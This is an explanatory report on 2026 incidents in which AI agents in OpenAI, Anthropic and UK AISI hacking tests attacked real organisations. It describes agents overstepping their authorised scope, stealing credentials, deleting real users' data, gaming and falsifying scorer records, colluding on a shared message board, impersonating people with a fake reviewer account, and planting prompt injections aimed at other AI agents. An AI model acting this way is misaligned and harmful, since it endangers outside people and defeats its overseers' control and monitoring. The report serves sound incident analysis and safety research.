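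On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the break-in or which model the agents used. It considered that someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or used an open model without restrictions, but not that the agents might have come from a test at an AI company.

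### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI read the disclosure and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI might have connected the intrusion to its own tests then. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with tools made for security research. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had cleaned up a server that its own hacking agents had taken over, and it had since restarted the tests. Searching the test records for Hugging Face's name would probably have shown whether OpenAI's agents were responsible. The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over, so finding out earlier would mainly have helped OpenAI, because its agents were still active inside its own network.

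The agents had taken over the rebuilt package server on 13 July. At 12:03 on 19 July, unusual use of the server's credentials triggered an alert, but the agents kept going. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. That afternoon they used a recently published Linux flaw to escape onto the machine hosting the package server, and they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In a separate run that day, agents running on a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves.

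Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. An agent had solved its task in the intended way three minutes earlier, according to OpenAI's table of events.

OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, more or less by accident. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its own evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and disclosed the incident publicly the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model.

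OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described the test environment as "highly isolated" and left out the events of May and June. For the first few weeks, Hugging Face supplied most of the detail. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points in OpenAI's update of 28 July. Hugging Face also corrected its account as it learned more, revising the reported length of the attack and clarifying on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers had not been involved.

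OpenAI first described the earlier events at Black Hat, including the notes in May and the takeover of the server in June. Willison's timeline of that talk does not include the internal team's observation in late May or the alert of 27 June. OpenAI disclosed both in the report of 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement.

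## Why OpenAI's agents did it: two accounts

OpenAI and METR each published an explanation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. OpenAI traced the behaviour to how it had trained its models. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined what the agents wrote and did from 7 to 13 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had read METR's drafts and supplied the data for its analysis. Any agreement between the two accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations.

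OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved make up 22% of the set, but they accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 accounted for the remaining 7%. Per task, that gives

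(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.47 ÷ 0.01 = 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the 93% refers to distinct tasks, agents can have discussed at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

An agent that solves its task stops, so the agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board. An impossible task therefore didn't necessarily make an agent 47 times as likely to misbehave. Still, METR came to a similar view by reading the agents' reasoning. The agents that started looking for a way to cheat through the package server usually had impossible tasks.

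Some of the tasks counted as solved may be impossible to solve legitimately. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If they are right, models had produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution, and some of OpenAI's "solved" tasks were successful cheats. The estimate could also be too high.

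### Agents that kept going

An impossible task does little harm if the agent gives up, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. OpenAI also set different limits on how much the agents could reason, some far above what customers get. The share of agents that used the message board rose with reasoning effort.

METR's reconstruction of one run illustrates this persistence. On 8 July an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 found it could create folders on the package server. Seven hours later it had concluded that its task was hopeless, because the program it was attacking discarded the only output that the flaw affected. By then it had noticed other agents using the same server, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. That folder became the first message on the main board.

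Part of the rise with reasoning effort may occur because longer runs give an agent more chances to come across the board. But OpenAI also found that agents turned to forbidden methods more often as their runs went on, and PHASEONE10841's run fits that pattern.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's most useful evidence concerns training, which METR's investigation did not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a forbidden method scores as well as a permitted one that produces the same result.

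In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site with an update time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used those rights to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward, while an agent that stopped and reported the problem would presumably have received none.

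In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the library itself, copied the code into its answer, and again earned a reward. In 2024, o1-preview had got around a broken task in a similar way during a test, but the agent's successes came during training, so they also shaped the model.

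OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from past training for similar cases. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and probing the environment for weaknesses had also become more common in at least one of those runs. Most of the cheating was much milder than in the two examples. For instance, agents found answers on public websites or in a program's version history. OpenAI also notes that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

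The agents' habit of messaging each other may have a similar origin. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone in most training and test settings, but in some it let a model delegate work to other agents and talk to them through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the models carried over what they learned in those settings. In rare cases, agents without the tool found traces of other agents in shared systems and began leaving them messages, for example by writing an answer to one question and a request for the answer to another into a web address.

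Over one training run, the overall rate of such messages stayed about the same, while serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The flat overall rate counts slightly against OpenAI's explanation, because training that rewarded messaging in general should have made it more common. But the rise in serious cases fits the explanation, because those messages were the most likely to have helped an agent's score.

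Rewards can't explain the first time an agent did any of this. Training strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, and the first agent to seize a machine to change a timestamp had never earned a reward for doing so. The agent probably only needed to be good at solving problems and have no strong aversion to solving them this way.

The training evidence also makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier. The damage in July was exceptional, but blocked tasks, persistent agents and notes from other agents had already occurred together in May, and the search of past training found the worrying behaviour becoming more common.

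### How the outside investigators worked

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information from their report. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with complete chains of thought. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

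The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later provided almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the board. To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

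The investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked what they could by hand. The AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no sign that the AI readers were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Its counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than its account of motives, which depends more on the readers' judgment.

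### The scale of the collaboration

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them were on the board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The others probably stayed out more because of timing than restraint. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. Most had been working on something else. On the morning of 11 July, participation was about 20%, then climbed steeply once an agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that messages mattered. The agents had mostly been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board,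 but the board spread one agent's discovery to hundreds of others, which then joined the attack.

The agents were also fairly well organised. One agent, which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, took over its notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents told others when to hold off or when they could veto a plan, though one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

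### A cheat the agents thought they could not use

METR found that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without attacking anything. If they had submitted these flags, they would have passed.

The agents expected a second check on how they had found the answer. The prompt told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. They had also read about the transcript reviewer in the ExploitGym paper and did not know that OpenAI's version of the test left it out. They believed that an agent whose transcript showed the flag too early was "poisoned" and would fail even if it later reached the same answer in a way that looked legitimate.

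Over the next few days, much of what the agents did was aimed at getting past a check that did not exist. Agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, and to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, nearly always to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. At least 96 agents, about 7% of those METR studied, succeeded in this on a small scale. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, because agents hoped that other models' test records stored there would reveal something about the scorer.

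OpenAI's test therefore included a warning about cheating but no check to back it up. The agents cheated anyway, and the warning gave them a reason to keep looking after they had the answer.

### What the agents knew

The agents understood that the attack was outside their task. METR used AI to read samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

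A few agents held back. One recognised that another had uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay out of it. A second had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another had found email credentials in the application on Modal and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a private dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face tokens and built the first malicious dataset vetoed this because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

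These scruples changed what some agents did, but rarely by much. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave reasons for continuing that were close to OpenAI's list of causes: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases, under half a percent, in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials, and another that there was no user to notify. Some took their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority. None of them looked for a way to reach a person, although agents in the same tests had worked hard to find routes to the internet. A reporting channel might have helped the few that considered telling a human, but most agents never seem to have thought of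 it.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI and METR agree on most of the chain of events. Impossible tasks led agents to search for other ways to pass, long runs gave them time to find some, and they spread what they found through the board. An OpenAI researcher also told METR about OpenAI's hypothesis that training in teamwork might explain why agents so readily took assignments from each other.

OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were trying to do at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR concluded that most agents were trying to understand the scorer and that stealing answers was a secondary aim.

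METR bases this on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI reader labelled every reason it found in each agent's reasoning, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
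| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons. METR's ranking depends on the AI reader's choice of one main motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Records of other runs are also ambiguous, because an agent could read them for an answer or for clues about how the scorer had judged it.

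Even so, METR's version is more plausible for many of these agents. They could already produce the flag and believed that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had no answer left to steal. OpenAI's broader label, reward hacking, fits both accounts, but the difference matters for prevention. Keeping answer keys out of reach would remove most of the incentive if agents were mainly trying to get answers, but not if they were mainly trying to fool the scorer.

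METR also describes agents helping each other in ways that the usual idea of reward hacking doesn't cover. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer or the test machines behaved, and other agents pressed them to go ahead. One agent was asked to end its run early, though it had a very large remaining budget. It worried about losing its chance, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

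As that remark suggests, the sacrifice was often smaller than it looked. Many volunteers believed they were already "poisoned", and recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left. An agent in that position gave up almost nothing by helping, but it gained nothing either, so a model that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. We can't tell from the transcripts whether these agents had something like loyalty to the group or had simply learned in training to do what other agents asked.

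### What the evidence cannot settle

The largest gap in the evidence is the link between training and the attack. OpenAI has shown that similar behaviour earned rewards and became more common, but not how the model would have behaved without those rewards. To find out, it would have to train a comparable model with the rewarded cheats removed and give it the same tests. Anthropic came closer to this experiment when it compared versions of Mythos 5 trained with and without a set of impossible tasks, but that is a different model and the result was unclear.

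GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is also hard to interpret. It suggests that an agent could join without the research model's unusual training. But neither OpenAI nor METR has published how many agents of each model started the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether research-model agents were more likely to take part than Sol agents.

OpenAI ran one experiment that varied a possible cause. It measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. If the result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on the model's instructions and surrounding software as well as on its training. OpenAI called this work preliminary and did not name the model.

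METR could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

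## The four break-ins Anthropic found in its own test records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for cases where Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have done so, and it stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins. Anthropic told Irregular, which had built the exercises, on 27 July, began contacting the three affected organisations, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

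### Three searches

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online. Anthropic used AI agents to search them so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. It contained the fourth break-in, from January 2026.

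Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training tasks, the logs of agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, a little under 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

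A search like this can establish that an incident happened, because staff can read the transcript and ask the affected organisation. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unknown incident would be.

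The method could also miss incidents. The first stage may have dropped runs in which an agent went online without leaving a recognisable address in the transcript. The second stage relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, and one of Anthropic's monitors later failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated.

Anthropic's conclusion also doesn't rule out less serious incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In October, Anthropic disclosed more activity by its agents on outside websites. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, quotes a New York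 Times report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. These submissions are less serious than a break-in, so they don't contradict the September finding.

The searches also don't show how likely Claude is to attack a real system. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But the total number of runs includes all those in which Claude could have got online, even those whose tasks gave it no reason to try.

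Anthropic had to search old records because it had watched few of these tests closely as they ran. In August, it acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk tests live, but that for most tests it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### One misconfiguration, several ways out

Anthropic named Irregular as its partner in the first three cases, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies it as the partner in the fourth. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it until July. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and that it fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular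 CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

Other clients of Irregular were affected too. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had had the problem. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had also had it.

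The agents reached the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7's sandbox had a direct link to it. Mythos 5 got access using credentials it found inside the exercise. The internal research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, and the early Opus 4.6 had used the same route months before. A tester who checked only the agent's own machine could therefore have missed most of these openings. Anthropic concluded that someone should have checked every path to the internet before the tests began.

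The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could search for the flag. In the exercise that led Opus 4.7 to a real company, the instructions gave the target's name and internal network addresses, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. So the agent knew where to start but had no rule for what to do if the flag wasn't there. Anthropic thought in July that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope.

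Three of the four agents went outside the test only after losing their target or running out of ideas for attacking it. OpenAI's agents had also mostly looked for other routes when they could not solve their tasks, though they had to break through a barrier to get online.

### Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. It found a document saying that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the user's machine to install it. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but is not sure. The plan would have harmed nobody in a sealed exercise, but Mythos 5 had access to the real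 PyPI.

To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. To buy one, it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The model had settled on its plan by about the 70th action and published the package at around the 1,400th, so these preparations took up roughly 70% of the run's 1,881 actions.

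The model had noticed near the start, at action 81, that the registry's bot protection seemed like the real internet. It then reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but decided that it was probably in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections as secure, and it took the machines' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged.

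Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. The model did not recognize the company and mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

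The damage probably stayed this small because hardly anyone else had a reason to install the package, whose name appeared only in a fictional company's instructions.

### Opus 4.7 attacks the wrong company

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the right target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name.

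Within the next 100 actions, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, read other personal data, deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. It lost access about 50 actions later, when the company's system stopped responding. When Anthropic described the incident in July, it mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion.

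In three other runs of the exercise, the model attacked the same company. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the website was reachable. Both were true because Irregular had made two mistakes.

Irregular blamed the matching name on "human oversight". It usually checks that its fictional companies don't share a name with real ones, but it missed this one, whose web domain it said was not widely known. The Record noted that Irregular's post examined only this one of Anthropic's four break-ins, and quoted a critic who accused the firm of "wordplay". The omission matters because a better name check would have prevented this break-in but none of the other three.

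### A research model loses its target

The third case involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. The model was working on its exercise as intended when the test environment shut down the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours in Irregular's exercise. The runs in these four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a long run could outlast its target.

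While searching for the missing machine, the model ended up on the internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran experiments to test whether that internet was real, and spent roughly 50,000 tokens thinking about the question. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, though most of its evidence indicated that the internet was real.

The model then scanned around 9,000 addresses and assumed the machines near its old target were other contestants' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, using passwords and access tokens, an exposed page that revealed credentials, and a common flaw in the way a web application handles database queries. (Anthropic's September assessment first said the model had got into several systems, which the company corrected a day later.) The model downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the machine remotely.

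In one run, the model found that its target was offline. More than 700 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped attacking it. This was the only run that ended because the model decided to leave a real victim alone.

### Opus 4.6 tries to give up

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made the target of its exercise unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model determined that it could no longer complete the task and ran a command to abandon it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

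With no way to stop, Opus 4.6 began exploring and found an outside party's machine. It used a password from a file on the machine to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to get into, and read one person's private information. It kept going until it used up its token budget.

Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. At one point it considered that they were probably unrelated machines in the same cloud, but it carried on and never questioned whether it had permission.

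Anthropic has studied this case in less depth than the others. It is also less worried about it, mainly because the model tried to quit. That seems a reasonable judgment about the model, since a working way to quit would probably have ended the run before it reached anyone else's computer, although the model's reluctance did not reduce the harm to the victim.

This was also Anthropic's best chance to prevent the later break-ins. The other three happened in April or later, in tests by the same partner. The research model went out by the same route Opus 4.6 had found. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, they could have discovered the open connection at least two months before any of those incidents.

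### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged that the first three cases had more to do with faulty test operations than with misaligned models. It argued that the models had been told they were offline and had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model had decided to stop, because that model was the newest of the three, but it warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

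The first public explanation was that the models had mostly acted on a false belief. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement saying so, although the headline described an escape and no model had needed to break out of anything. Irregular agreed in mid-August, writing that the models had mainly believed they were in simulated environments.

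Some facts Anthropic published in July already fitted this explanation badly. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real in all four runs. Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then took more than 1,300 actions to carry it out. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal, but it treated this as something to improve in training, not as the main cause.

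By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a security failure combined with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still considered it an open question whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real.

In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation. It now attributed to the models biased reasoning, meaning that they tended to read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were ready to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said, and explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Its researchers had since run replay experiments, in which they restarted the models from points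 in the recorded runs, and one of these suggested that the research model's decision to stop had been partly luck.

In July, Anthropic singled out Opus 4.7's attack as having the most serious impact, but in September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. These judgments are compatible, because Opus 4.7 took and deleted real people's data, while Mythos 5 had to explain away far more evidence to keep going.

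After the correction, Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The open connection let the models reach real systems, and the alignment problems help explain why they attacked them. Anthropic also maintains that each model worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did.

The July explanation was better for Anthropic, which sells these models, so the reversal is more credible. But the September findings are still a developer's assessment of its own products, and they depend on difficult judgments about what a model believes. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's account of its reasoning.

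## The UK AI Security Institute's test and the attempt on an open-source project

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI's agents targeted real people during a test in which AISI had deliberately given them internet access. The Anthropic break-ins depended on an accidental internet connection, but a wrong setting does not explain what AISI's agents did. AISI recorded the events as security incident INC-2026-07-28-01 and published an account on 4 August, with a longer technical report.

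### Two ranges, seven models

AISI was comparing DL-v1, a cyber range it already used, with DL-v2, a new and harder one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

None of the agents escaped its sandbox. They had internet access so that they could download tools, and the cyber classifiers were off. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so only its hacking tests, where an agent could do the most damage online, lacked them.

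### The wrong project

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours and used Claude Mythos 5. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a real developer on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) traces the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had already seen in its sandbox's record of recent internet lookups. The agent took this as a sign that the developer was part of the exercise, and decided that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a machine in the range. Opus 4.7 had made a similar mistake when it attacked a real company because the name matched.

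The agent chose a network-scanning program called myNetwork. It opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The change supposedly fixed a crash, but it contained hidden code for installing malware. If the project's maintainer had accepted the change, the malware could have reached anyone who installed the new version.

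The agent also tried other ways to get the change accepted. Willison (2026), who quotes the technical report at length, says it emailed two maintainers under made-up identities and made five file transfers. Some of the messages carried malware meant to steal GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent approve the change itself. On another of the developer's projects, it posted a bug report with a hidden prompt injection, text that an AI coding assistant might read as a command. It also faked a message from a bot to tell the next AI agent that the change had been approved.

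This plan depended on deceiving particular people, unlike the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's test.

### An argument on GitHub

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 internship rejections. According to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), he noticed the malware and posted a warning on the project's page.

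The agent replied that its code was harmless. It then edited the pull request and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the edit only replaced the malware with a new variant. The agent also created a second account, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, and used it to say that she had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own so that the comment would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used its first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

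This nearly worked on Demir, who told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and concluded he had been right. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir thought he had been arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. The agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outsider, probably Demir, who was testing its code. This gave it little, because he had isolated the code before running it. AISI also concedes that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and that stopping it depended on people being alert. The code might have got through if the maintainer had been busier or if no stranger had happened to be reading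 the project that week.

### Accounts left for other agents

Agents in other runs did less serious things, though some also broke GitHub's rules. For instance, they created several malicious repositories, which led GitHub to suspend an account. The agent appealed the suspension.

One agent used a public GitHub repository as a message board, where it offered to work with other agents on the same challenge. It left accounts and files there with instructions, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had also found each other through a shared server, but inside OpenAI's own network. AISI's agents communicated in public, so blocking a link between their sandboxes would not have stopped them.

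A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also found a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public, and used it while investigating whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub for updates. It also tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside network services. AISI counted all this as one action. Sol's second action was to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

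### From the alert to the shutdown

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent in the worst run had been using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reading its transcript within minutes and found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

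AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI then searched all 122 runs with automated tools and expert readers, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

The response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The alert was also partly luck, because the monitoring picked up an unusual kind of traffic and nothing was checking whether the agents were attacking outsiders. If the agent had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of them only from a complaint or from reading the transcripts later.

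### How often agents overstepped

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
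| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The intervals show roughly which underlying rates would fit the results. They use Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula works badly with so few cases. For Sol, it would give a range that starts below zero.

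Mythos 5 probably oversteps more often than Sol. If both models were equally likely to overstep, Mythos 5 would have had less than a 2% chance of producing at least nine of the ten affected runs. The other five models didn't overstep in this test, but this is limited evidence that they rarely would, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

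All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but they were not. Once one agent had left a working account and instructions in public, later agents that found them could more easily do the same. The nine affected runs are therefore partly the result of one event, and they are weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than nine separate decisions would be. If, for illustration, the sharing halved the effective number of Mythos 5 runs, the model's interval would widen to about 9–42%. The sharing may also have raised the rate above what it would have been if agents had never found each other's accounts. For example, one of the two actions in Sol's only affected run relied on another agent's token.

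A rate per run also ignores severity. A reader of the technical report, commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), wrote that seven of the 19 actions occurred in the myNetwork run. That run counts as one affected run, as does the run with Sol's failed server. The same reader noted that Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run where it overstepped.

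### The causes AISI gives

AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task, and lists four things that contributed to how they went about it. (The technical report has five, according to Out-Law News, and includes the disabled safeguards.)

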